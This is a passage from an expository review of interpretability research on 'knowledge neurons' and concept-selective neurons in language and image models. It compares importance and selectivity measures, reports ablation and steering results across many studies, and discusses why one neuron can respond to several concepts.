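Dai and colleagues compared facts with one another when they moved from finding neurons to editing them. Before replacing a fact's answer with a false one, they kept only the neurons that appeared on the lists of fewer than 10% of the facts with the same relation. After the edit, the false answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Later methods such as inverse cluster attribution include the comparison with other concepts in the ranking.

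Other models may have many more general-purpose neurons than BERT. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) scored the neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts. Paraphrases cannot filter out such neurons, because a neuron that scores highly for almost every fact will also score highly for almost every phrasing of one fact. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, so a high rank did not mean that a neuron supported the answer.

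Three of these eight neurons (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910) are also on Niu and colleagues' list for masculine pronouns in GPT-2. According to Balogh, these three push the model towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and". Someone who saw only the pronoun list could easily think they were about gender. Balogh's experiment is small and covers one layer, and it does not show whether BERT's knowledge neurons are of the same kind.

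### When phrasings disagree

The filter can also remove neurons that do express the fact, if different phrasings rely on different neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They made a separate list for each phrasing of a fact and calculated

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of neurons on the lists of at least two phrasings}}{\text{number of neurons on the list of at least one phrasing}} .$$

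This is a lenient measure, because a neuron counts as consistent if it appears for two phrasings out of eight or nine. Even so, the results of Chen and colleagues imply an average of about 0.13 in GPT-2 and 0.05 in Llama 3 when using the scores of Dai and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also divided facts into consistent and inconsistent ones. Three localisation methods all classed the same 77% of facts in Llama 3 as inconsistent. That percentage depends on the threshold they chose, but consistency was low in both groups, averaging 0.16 among the facts they called consistent and 0.03 among the rest.

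Some of the disagreement may come from the cut-off. A neuron that reaches 0.21 of the maximum on one phrasing and 0.19 on the next drops off the list, although its contribution has barely changed. But borderline neurons alone can't easily explain the difference Chen and colleagues found between inconsistent and consistent facts when they tried to erase them by setting the weights of the listed neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons listed for one phrasing scored 0.34 on that phrasing and only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were about equal, at 0.28 and 0.30.

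Erasing the neurons of all phrasings together raised the score on other phrasings to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and lowered the score for leaving unrelated questions unaffected from 0.90 to 0.50. For these facts, a short list misses most of what supports the answer, and extending it until it is complete adds neurons that the model needs for many other things. Chen and colleagues conclude that many neurons are tied to how a question is phrased rather than to a fact, and that attention determines which of them the model uses.

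*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) relies on the opposite assumption, that a fact's neurons are the same for simple questions and reasoning questions. It uses the activity of these neurons to judge whether a model recalls the fact during multi-step reasoning, which works only if the assumption holds. The paper calls this a cornerstone of its experiments. Given the low consistency in Llama 3, researchers would need to check this assumption for each model and each kind of question.

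*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes how two separate groups of neurons may hold the same fact, so that the model needs only one group. Each group may also hold other facts. A fact can then have more than one valid list of neurons, and none of these lists is exclusive to that fact.

### Grammar as a test case

Niu and colleagues applied the procedure to grammar to see whether it finds anything particular to facts. Grammar suits this test because it has clear right and wrong answers, such as "those horses" rather than "that horses". They took 1,000 sentence pairs and extracted 283 combinations of "this", "that", "these" or "those" with a noun. They inserted each combination into all 1,000 sentences and ran the search with the same 20% cut, 70% starting value and target of two to five neurons.

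The neuron for plural words in layer 9 of BERT, whose effect on "scattered" made its meaning doubtful, appeared on the list for every combination with "these" or "those". A second neuron, in layer 10, appeared for about 90% of the combinations with "this" and 80% with "that". Neither neuron appeared for words of the opposite grammatical number. Another neuron, in layer 11, appeared even more often for the singular words, but Niu and colleagues excluded it by hand because it also had strong effects in the 3% of "these" combinations where it appeared. This exclusion selected for specificity in a way that the procedure does not.

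By the same measures, grammar was as localised as facts. Obtaining a short list of neurons required a $p$ between 62% and 78% for six types of determiner-noun agreement, within the 52% to 81% range for the factual relations. The neurons for both grammar and facts were mostly in the top layers.

Other lists from the same study have neurons in common. Neuron 942 in layer 7 of BERT is on the lists for both masculine and feminine pronouns in sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself". It may support words ending in "-self" regardless of gender. The prompts for each gender all require a word like this, so the sharing filter would keep such a neuron on both lists.

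Switching off the grammar neurons noticeably changed BERT's probabilities but rarely changed which form it ranked higher. The correct form was still more probable in at least 94% of cases, and the largest drop was 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues, who used knowledge neurons to edit two other language models, T5-XL and GPT-J. The edits produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge-neuron thesis is at best an oversimplification. In their view, a lot of information is concentrated in these neurons, but the rest of the model still determines the final output.

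Those who believe that facts are localised can reply that a network might store facts and grammar in the same way, so finding neurons for one does not rule out neurons for the other. This is sound, but it means accepting that the procedure alone cannot identify a neuron as holding knowledge. They can also reply that we should expect edits to have weak effects when a fact has back-up neurons, but this means abandoning the idea that a fact depends on two to five neurons.

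They can also cite newer evidence from a different kind of search. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that represent a person or place rather than a fact. Their prompts keep the name and change what they ask about, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They ranked neurons by activation at the last token of the name, without using gradients. For each neuron, they computed $z$, the number of standard deviations by which its activation differs from its mean on 399 generic prompts, and then the score

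$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the prompts about one name. The score is high for neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. Because $z$ is relative to generic text, a neuron that is equally active everywhere scores low, which the procedure of Dai and colleagues does not ensure.

Yona and colleagues took the top neuron for each of 200 well-known names in Qwen2.5-7B and multiplied its activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had such a selective effect without destabilising the model. They also replaced names in questions with a placeholder and switched on the matching neuron. The right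 answer was then among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the 109 questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they switched on the neuron for a different name. Misspellings and foreign spellings of a name mostly led to the same neuron.

These results are good evidence that a single neuron can have a large and selective effect. But reversing a neuron's sign is a more drastic change than setting it to zero, and Yona and colleagues tuned the strength of the activation they inserted for each name. The effects were also weaker in the six other models they studied. The experiment isn't evidence for neurons specific to single facts either, since the Obama neuron affects the model's answers about Obama in general. Nearly all the name neurons were in the first six layers, far from the top layers where Dai and colleagues found theirs. The two searches therefore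 seem to find neurons involved in different steps of the same process, with the early ones identifying the subject and the later ones promoting the answer.

### Broader concepts

The procedure becomes more ambitious when the target is an abstract quality such as truthfulness. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Their prompts give one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order, and ask the model to choose. With integrated gradients, they computed each neuron's score for the correct letter and subtracted its score for the incorrect letter:

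$$D_i = \mathrm{Attr}_i(\text{correct letter}) - \mathrm{Attr}_i(\text{incorrect letter}).$$

They used only questions that the model answered correctly. As in the original procedure, a neuron's value had to exceed a fraction of the highest value, this time on at least 40% of the questions. They selected neurons on one half of the data and used the other half to test whether the average of $D_i$ was above zero, so that chance patterns in the first half could not inflate the test result.

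Li and colleagues applied this to six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and found between 35 and 655 neurons in each. Switching off 37 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 62.2% to 43.3%, while switching off 37 random neurons made no difference. In the other models, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 12.5 percentage points. The effect was fairly even across the question categories, though weaker for questions that depend on details about celebrities.

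The questions differ in subject, wording and answer, so the sharing filter removes far more here than it does with paraphrases of one fact. But the questions all still require the model to choose a letter. The subtraction removes neurons that raise A and B equally, but it keeps any neuron that strengthens whichever letter the model already favours, because on correctly answered questions that is always the correct letter. Such a neuron would score just as well on a question unrelated to the concept, such as which of two words is longer.

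Tests on two other datasets do not show whether the neurons are specific to truthfulness, because both datasets also ask the model to choose between given answers. Accuracy fell in five of the six models on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, and in all six on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. In one model, OLMo 2 7B, accuracy dropped much further on MMLU (from 50.8% to 28.1%) than on TruthfulQA (from 50.8% to 49.4%). MMLU has four options per question, so 28.1% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. This result fits a general role in answering multiple-choice questions at least as well as a role in truthfulness. Li and colleagues set the score threshold for each model by hand, because lower thresholds included neurons that the model needed to follow instructions.

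Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, dispense with prompt-by-prompt scores altogether. They run examples of a concept through GPT-2 Large and average the final hidden states over all tokens and examples, which gives a single concept vector. They then feed this vector back into the model as if it were a word and switch off one neuron at a time. For a list $T$ of words that represent the concept, neuron $i$ scores

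$$E_i = \sum_{t \in T} \bigl|\log p_{\text{without } i}(t) - \log p(t)\bigr| .$$

This method uses ablation instead of gradients. It saves compute because it needs only one pass per neuron, however many examples there are. But the concept now has two definitions, the examples and the word list, and a neuron that changes the probability of all words alike can also score highly.

For hate speech, Kavuri and colleagues used 2,000 hateful comments from Wikipedia. They switched off the ten highest-scoring neurons and had the model predict the last token of ten of these comments. The average probability of the correct token fell to about 0.000005, whereas seven other ways of choosing neurons left it between 0.007 and 0.99. They took the drop as evidence that the neurons represent hate speech. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so random guessing would give the correct token a probability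 of about 0.00002, four times as much. Because the model did worse than random guessing, switching off the neurons probably damaged more than its ability to process hate speech. Repeating the test on harmless comments would show whether the model can still predict ordinary text.

The results for gender are more convincing because the score includes a competing concept. To find neurons for male stereotypes, Kavuri and colleagues subtracted each neuron's effect on words such as "she" and "mother" from its effect on words such as "he" and "father". They did the reverse for female stereotypes. When they asked the model for the gender of people described in short biographies, switching off 11 "male" neurons reduced its accuracy for men from 98.4% to 5.0% and raised it for women from 95.1% to 99.2%. Switching off 11 "female" neurons reduced accuracy for women to 2.9%, but for men only to 96.5%.

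These neurons affect one gender and not the other, but the word lists consist of gendered words rather than stereotypes, so a neuron that only promotes "he" would produce the same result. Kavuri and colleagues also tested the model on 561 sentence pairs about Indian stereotypes. It preferred the stereotypical version in 61.3% of pairs, and in close to 50% with 11 male or 11 female neurons switched off. An unbiased model would ideally score 50%, but so would a model that had lost the ability to tell the sentences apart.

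### Emotion without emotion words

The prompts determine what the list is about in all these searches, and Keeman (2026) shows in *Whether, Not Which* how much can depend on them. Earlier studies looked for emotion in language models using texts that name the emotion, such as "I was devastated". If every prompt for grief contains such a word, a sharing filter will keep neurons that respond to the word, and switching those neurons off cannot show whether they represent grief itself.

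Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey eight emotions through situations alone. One scene of grief describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn across from it. Each emotion appears in three subject areas, so that grief cannot be identified just by detecting a subject such as bereavement. Keeman compared these scenes with 80 texts that contain emotion words, using six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Keeman studied hidden states and whole layers rather than lists of neurons.

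Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, so the hidden states differ between emotional and neutral texts even without emotion words. Identifying which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, classifiers scored at least 0.999 on texts with emotion words and between 0.93 and 0.99 on the scenes, with the largest drops in the smallest models. Classifiers trained on texts with emotion words scored between 0.81 and 0.94 when Keeman applied them to the scenes, so much of what they had learned carried over, but some of it depended on the words. No independent panel checked whether readers agree on the emotion in each scene, so some of the drops could reflect ambiguous scenes.

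The choice of texts also changed which parts of a model appeared necessary. Keeman switched off the attention layers of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time and counted a layer as critical if accuracy at naming the emotion fell by more than 20%. In the instruction-tuned version, 1 of the 16 attention layers was critical for texts with emotion words and 12 were for the scenes. In the larger models, almost no attention layers were critical for either set.

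## Importance to the output and selective firing

In the larger models, Keeman's classifiers could use the hidden states to tell emotions apart, yet almost no single attention layer was critical for naming them. Similarly, a single neuron's firing can indicate a concept even if the output doesn't depend on that neuron. A neuron is important if the output depends on it, and selective if its firing separates the target concept from other inputs. It can have either property without the other, because its input vector determines when it fires, while its output vector and the later layers determine what effect the firing has.

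### How to measure each property

Importance always refers to an output. If $L(x)$ is the model's loss on text $x$, and $L_{-i}(x)$ is the loss after a researcher sets neuron $i$ to zero, the neuron's importance for a concept with texts $C$ is the average increase:

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\bigl[L_{-i}(x)-L(x)\bigr].$$

Attribution scores estimate this quantity or a similar one.

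Selectivity involves no output. The researcher records the neuron's activation on texts that express the concept and on texts that do not, then compares the two sets of numbers. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their means in units of their typical standard deviation:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_C-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_{\text{other}}^2\right)}} .$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random target text activates the neuron more than a random non-target text. It is 0.5 for a neuron that carries no information and 1 for perfect separation.

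To compute average precision, the researcher sorts all texts from highest to lowest activation. At each text that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of texts so far that express it, and then they average these shares.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation $a$ reduces uncertainty about the label $b$:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

It is zero if activation and label are independent. Unlike the other three measures, it does not distinguish a neuron that stops firing for the concept from one that fires for it.

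AUROC and average precision can differ sharply when the concept is rare. Suppose 10 texts out of 10,000 are about Dublin, and 90 other texts activate a neuron more strongly than any of the 10. The AUROC is 0.99, because the Dublin texts still activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the other texts. The average precision is only 0.06, because the 90 top-ranked texts are all false positives.

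*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) uses Knauer and Rodner's measure of a concept's share, with mutual information as the measure of association. In TabPFN, less than 1% of neurons had both a significant association with a diagnostic code and a significant share. The shares were smaller with hundreds of narrow diagnoses than with 24 broad ones. A share calculated this way still describes only when the neuron fires.

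### Four combinations

| | The output depends on the neuron | The output hardly depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| **It fires selectively** | A unit that fires for beds and that an image network needs to recognise bedrooms | A neuron that fires only on French text but has almost no effect on later layers |
| **It does not fire selectively** | A neuron with the same high activation on every text, which every answer needs | A neuron that stays close to zero on every text |

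*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) found whole sets of neurons like the French neuron for other languages. It tested LAPE, a popular method that records how often each neuron's activation is positive in each language and picks the neurons for which these frequencies are most uneven. Setting the English neurons to zero in Llama 2 7B left accuracy on an English exam at 45.8%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 42.5%. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons raised accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 38.3%.

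Part of the problem may be how LAPE defines firing. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares a neuron's full range of activations in different languages, including negative values, and picks neurons whose distributions barely overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the English neurons chosen by LAPE again had no measurable effect. When the researchers instead chose neurons by overlap and replaced each one's activation with its average in the other languages, the loss on English Wikipedia text rose by 1.47. This suggests that the model did have English-selective neurons that mattered, and that LAPE missed them because it counts positive activations.

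A neuron with the same activation on every text carries no information about any concept, so no selectivity measure would pick it out, but later layers may still depend on its constant value. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units in an image network mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified small sets of critical neurons in language models. Removing a whole set reduced the scores of three 70-billion-parameter models to zero on every task, but removing any one neuron did little, so testing neurons one at a time would have made them all seem unimportant.

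Neurons that fire stably can also be important to the output. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) changed the script or word order of texts and found that the neurons least affected by these changes mattered most for generation.

### The dispute over class-selective units

Researchers debated the relation between the two properties in image networks before they took it up in language models. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

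$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean for all other classes. The index runs from 0 for a unit with no preference to 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded the rise in loss.

In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network that classified ten kinds of object, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. Measuring selectivity with mutual information gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

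Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall performance hides damage to single classes. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that fires for beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy dropped by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Across units, removing more selective ones tended to do less damage overall but more damage to the worst-affected class.

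Much of this pattern arises because averaging over all classes makes the most specific units look unimportant. If a unit served exactly one of 365 equally common classes, removing it could lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. The effect is weaker with ten classes but still present. The relevant measure for a concept neuron is its importance for the target concept, as in the formula for $\mathrm{Imp}_i(C)$.

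The class that most activates a unit is an unreliable guide to what the unit does. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note that the class most impaired by ablating a unit is not always the one for which the unit fires. They also warn that ablating one unit can have little effect because others duplicate its function. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites an experiment that removed several units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial.

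To avoid these problems, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. In one network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Training for more selectivity made all their networks perform worse. Networks can thus learn these tasks without selective units, but this does not show that the selective units in an ordinary network have no effect on its output.

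The importance of selective units also depends on the stage of training and the layer. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied an image network during training. Selectivity rose sharply at the start and then fell in the early and middle layers. Removing selective units from those layers did the most harm early in training, but always less than removing random ones. In the last block of layers, which feeds the decision, selective units mattered more than random ones throughout training.

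Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, questioned whether units with high selectivity indices are very selective. One unit in the image network AlexNet had an index of 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed Monarch butterflies. But those 59 were 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 other Monarch images did not activate the unit at all. When the activation threshold was set to best balance hits against false alarms, about 99% of the images above it showed something else.

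Two features of the data explain the high index. The unit's activation was zero on more than 80% of all images, which kept its average for other classes low. Monarchs also made up less than 0.2% of the images, so even at a modest false-alarm rate, false alarms far outnumbered hits.

### An audit of 17 language models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the two properties across 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 44 matched sentences in Chinese and English, 32 for finding neurons and 12 for testing. They ranked the neurons for each language by the average absolute value of gradient × activation, with the model's loss as the output. Then they set the top fraction to zero and measured the loss on both languages, using random sets of equal size for comparison.

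Let $\Delta_{\text{zh}}(N)$ and $\Delta_{\text{en}}(N)$ be the increases in Chinese and English loss when the neurons in set $N$ are off. The selectivity of each ablation is

$$S_{\text{zh}} = \Delta_{\text{zh}}(N_{\text{zh}})-\Delta_{\text{en}}(N_{\text{zh}}), \qquad S_{\text{en}} = \Delta_{\text{en}}(N_{\text{en}})-\Delta_{\text{zh}}(N_{\text{en}}).$$

Despite its name, this kind of selectivity describes how much ablating the neurons damages the output, not when they fire. The interaction adds together, for the two sets, the damage each ablation does to the set's own language minus the damage it does to the other language. It is positive if own-language damage is greater in total.

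| Model | Chinese, $S_{\text{zh}}$ | English, $S_{\text{en}}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.3 | 0.7* | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 | −1.5 | 6.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9.1 | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | 9.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.8 | 1.1* | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
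| Gemma-2-9B | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 4.6 | −0.7 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.5 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.1 | 0.3* | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7* | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.3 | 0.5* | 2.8 |

Chinese selectivity was significantly positive in all 17 models. English selectivity was significantly positive only in the five marked with an asterisk. The sum was significantly positive in all 17.

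Neuropsychologists would call the result in those five models a double dissociation. If a patient with damage to one brain region loses ability A but keeps ability B, the region may serve A specifically, or A may just be easier to disrupt. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, who loses B but keeps A rules out the explanation that A is just easier to disrupt. Here, switching off the Chinese neurons must hurt the model's Chinese more than its English, and switching off the English neurons must do the reverse.

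The Chinese results alone could just mean that Chinese is the more fragile language. Suppose that ablating any set of neurons raises the loss by 6.5 more on Chinese than on English. This would add 6.5 to $S_{\text{zh}}$ and subtract 6.5 from $S_{\text{en}}$. Correcting for the difference in Llama-3.1-70B would change the scores from 8.8 and −4.2 to 2.3 and 2.3. The sum is 4.6 either way because the two errors cancel, so the positive sums are better evidence of language-specific neurons than the Chinese results alone. Fragility would also fit the smaller Chinese effects in the Qwen models (1.0 to 3.3, against 4.6 to 9.8 in the others). Alibaba, a Chinese company, develops the Qwen models, so they have probably learned from more Chinese text.

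Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons in nine of the models by the difference in their activation between the languages, rather than by contribution. Chinese and English selectivity were now each significant in seven of the nine. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, although the equal counts show only that it disappeared. Whether English neurons seemed to exist therefore depended on whether the ranking used contribution or firing. Surprisingly, firing found English neurons with a selective effect more often than attribution did, even though it had failed in Le and Li's experiment. The two studies measured firing differently, so neither result establishes how well firing predicts importance in general.

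Some of the effects are also large enough that they should be interpreted with caution. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, setting the Chinese neurons to zero raised the average loss per token by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence and 0.5 on an English one. A rise of 10.7 means that the probability of the correct token fell, on average, by a factor of about 44,000. This suggests that zeroing the neurons broke the model's processing of Chinese altogether. Wu and colleagues recommend repeating the test with more sentences and with the neurons set to their average activations instead of zero.

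A separate part of the audit shows how easily researchers can overestimate selectivity. In one model, the neurons most selective for concepts such as Paris had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to find them, but only about 2 on new sentences. If the activations follow normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.92. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and few sentences, some neurons will separate those sentences well by luck, and a search for the most selective neurons will pick them. For several concepts, d′ on new sentences was lower than it was for made-up concepts.

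### Psychological concept neurons

Selecting neurons by their firing and then changing their activations directly tests whether selectivity brings control over the output. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, did this for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They gave Llama 3 8B the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, each of which belongs to one trait, and asked it to name the trait. For each trait, they ranked neurons by average precision.

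To make the model mistake one trait for another, they raised the target trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their activations and lowered the true trait's neurons to the 1st percentile. They first did this with the top 30% of neurons in layer 16 (about 4,300). A linear classifier that predicts the trait from the hidden state then switched to the target in more than 80% of cases for some traits, with few switches to any third trait. The switch to the target came from raising its neurons. Lowering the true trait's neurons alone mostly scattered the classifier's predictions across the other traits.

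Control over the model's own answers was much weaker. Changing neurons in layer 16 alone almost never produced the target answer. When Harada and Hamada changed the top 30% of neurons across the whole model, more than 130,000 per trait, the success rate reached roughly 50% at best. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often led to "extraversion" instead. The model generated only a single label from a list of five, so the experiment does not show whether these neurons influence the personality expressed in free writing.

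The difference makes sense because the MLP neurons add their output directly to the hidden state that the classifier reads, whereas the model's answer also depends on how later layers process that state. Harada and Hamada also appear to have selected and tested the neurons on the same 60 statements, so the problem Wu and colleagues found with d′ may apply here too.

### Neurons driven by a concept's absence

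Some neurons matter for a concept because they are inactive when it is present. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes a concept's absence if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron from a source of positive input and a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept.

A neuron might have an activation of 4 on English text and 0 on French text, and lower the logits of French words when active. On French prompts, gradient × activation is 0 because the activation is 0, and zeroing the neuron changes nothing, even though the model can produce French only because the neuron is inactive. Attribution patching from an English prompt finds it. If the gradient of a French word's logit with respect to the neuron is −0.5, inserting the English activation has an estimated effect of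 $(4-0)\times(-0.5)=-2$ on that logit.

Selectivity measures can miss the same neuron. Its d′ is strongly negative and its AUROC is close to 0, so sorting by either measure from highest to lowest puts it at the bottom. An AUROC of 0.02 is as informative as one of 0.98, and mutual information would rank neurons with those two values equally.

Hesse and colleagues tested for such units in image classifiers. For each unit in VGG19's last layer before the output, they took the 100 images that activated it most. The average activation was 2.98. Pasting a random patch into a corner of each image reduced the average to 2.68, and pasting in the kind of patch that activated the unit least reduced it to 0.94. Features of one dog breed often inhibited units that fired for a similar breed. To find what inhibits an output, they calculate its attribution on images of other classes, where the inhibiting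 features are present and receive negative scores.

A correction can leave a bias in place if it ignores how the model responds to a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. A standard correction penalised the model for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. Accuracy was still only 41% on test images with the patches beside the malignant lesions instead, because the model treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the model for using the missing patch as well raised accuracy to 59%.

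All these experiments used image networks. The language-model neurons that distinguish English by negative activations are a related case, but researchers have not yet shown that English text inhibits them in Hesse and colleagues' sense.

### Which property each use needs

A monitor only reads the neuron's activation, so the neuron must be selective, whether or not the model uses it. Selectivity should be tested on new texts in which the concept is as rare as it will be in practice, which makes average precision more useful than AUROC. For explaining an answer or erasing a concept, the neuron must be important to the relevant outputs. Steering a model towards a concept requires separate evidence of what happens when the neuron's activation increases. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, fixing the most selective single neurons at high values made the text worse without producing the concept.

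A neuron's importance is measured only on the target texts, so high importance does not imply specificity. Besides neurons selected by LAPE, Le and Li tested neurons selected by an attribution method. Switching off the attribution-selected neurons for Vietnamese lowered accuracy in Vietnamese from 37.2% to 22.3%, so these neurons were clearly important. It also lowered accuracy in English from 45.8% to 35.2%, almost as much as switching off the English set did.

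In the ideal case, a selective neuron's activation is exactly zero on every text without the concept, so zeroing it cannot change the model's computation on those texts. Real neurons with high selectivity scores can be far from this ideal. The butterfly unit was active on more than 120,000 images, of which fewer than 1,200 showed Monarchs, so removing it would also change the network's computation on all the others. Even an ideal neuron could affect unrelated texts under steering, which activates it where it would normally be inactive.

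## Why one neuron responds to several concepts

Le and Li found that the neurons with the highest attribution scores for Vietnamese mattered for English too. A neuron that ranks highly for more than one concept is a shared neuron, whatever the reason. Some researchers call all such neurons polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), for example, uses the word this way and reports that the top neurons for positive and negative film reviews in GPT-2 overlap by more than 60%. But both kinds of review are English texts that express opinions about films, so a neuron could matter for both without having two meanings.

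*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses "polysemantic" only for neurons that fire for several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues also require that both concepts produce a large activation and that changing that activation affects the model's behaviour for both. To call a shared neuron polysemantic in this stricter sense, a researcher has to rule out four explanations that are more ordinary.

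### Five reasons for a high rank on two concepts

A neuron can respond to concepts that seem unrelated. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image network that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. One can test whether two concepts are unrelated by presenting each one alone, in varied settings, and checking whether different inputs activate the neuron in the two cases. Even then, the concepts may share something that nobody has thought of.

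A neuron may respond to several concepts because it detects a broader concept that includes them. For example, a neuron that ranks highly for both poodles and terriers may detect dogs in general. If so, it should also fire for breeds not in the original comparison. Such a neuron represents only one concept, but it is not specific to poodles, and removing it would also affect the model's recognition of terriers.

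Some neurons respond to several concepts because they serve a general function, such as handling punctuation or the format of an answer. For example, a neuron that helps the model pick a letter will rank highly for any concept tested with multiple-choice questions, as may have happened with the truth neurons. To check for this, researchers can ask the same questions in free form and ask unrelated questions with lettered options. A format neuron will matter only when the question has lettered options.

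A neuron can score highly for a concept only because that concept often appears in the test data alongside another one. Suppose a neuron contributes 1 to the output on every text that mentions rain and 0 on all others. If 80% of the test texts about Ireland mention rain, the neuron's average score for Ireland is 0.8, even though it scores 0 on the texts about Ireland that don't mention rain. Varying the subject of the texts, as Keeman did for each emotion, guards against this.

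Co-occurrence in the training data is different because it may lead the network to really learn one unit for both concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives this effect for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into separate features. In its analysis, the effect depends on how often two concepts appear together, not on whether they are correlated. For example, two independent concepts that each appear in half of all texts appear together in a quarter of all texts, even though they are uncorrelated.

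A neuron may respond to several concepts because they share an output token. For example, a neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" will rank highly for every fact with that answer. To detect this, researchers can keep the fact but change the answer word, for instance by asking for the answer in another language or by asking a yes-or-no question. A neuron that promotes the original word should then stop contributing.

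Two concepts can also share an input word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 words with several meanings, such as "bank". They compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences that used the same word or different words, with the same or different meanings. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. A neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside may therefore respond to the word "bank" rather than combine two concepts.

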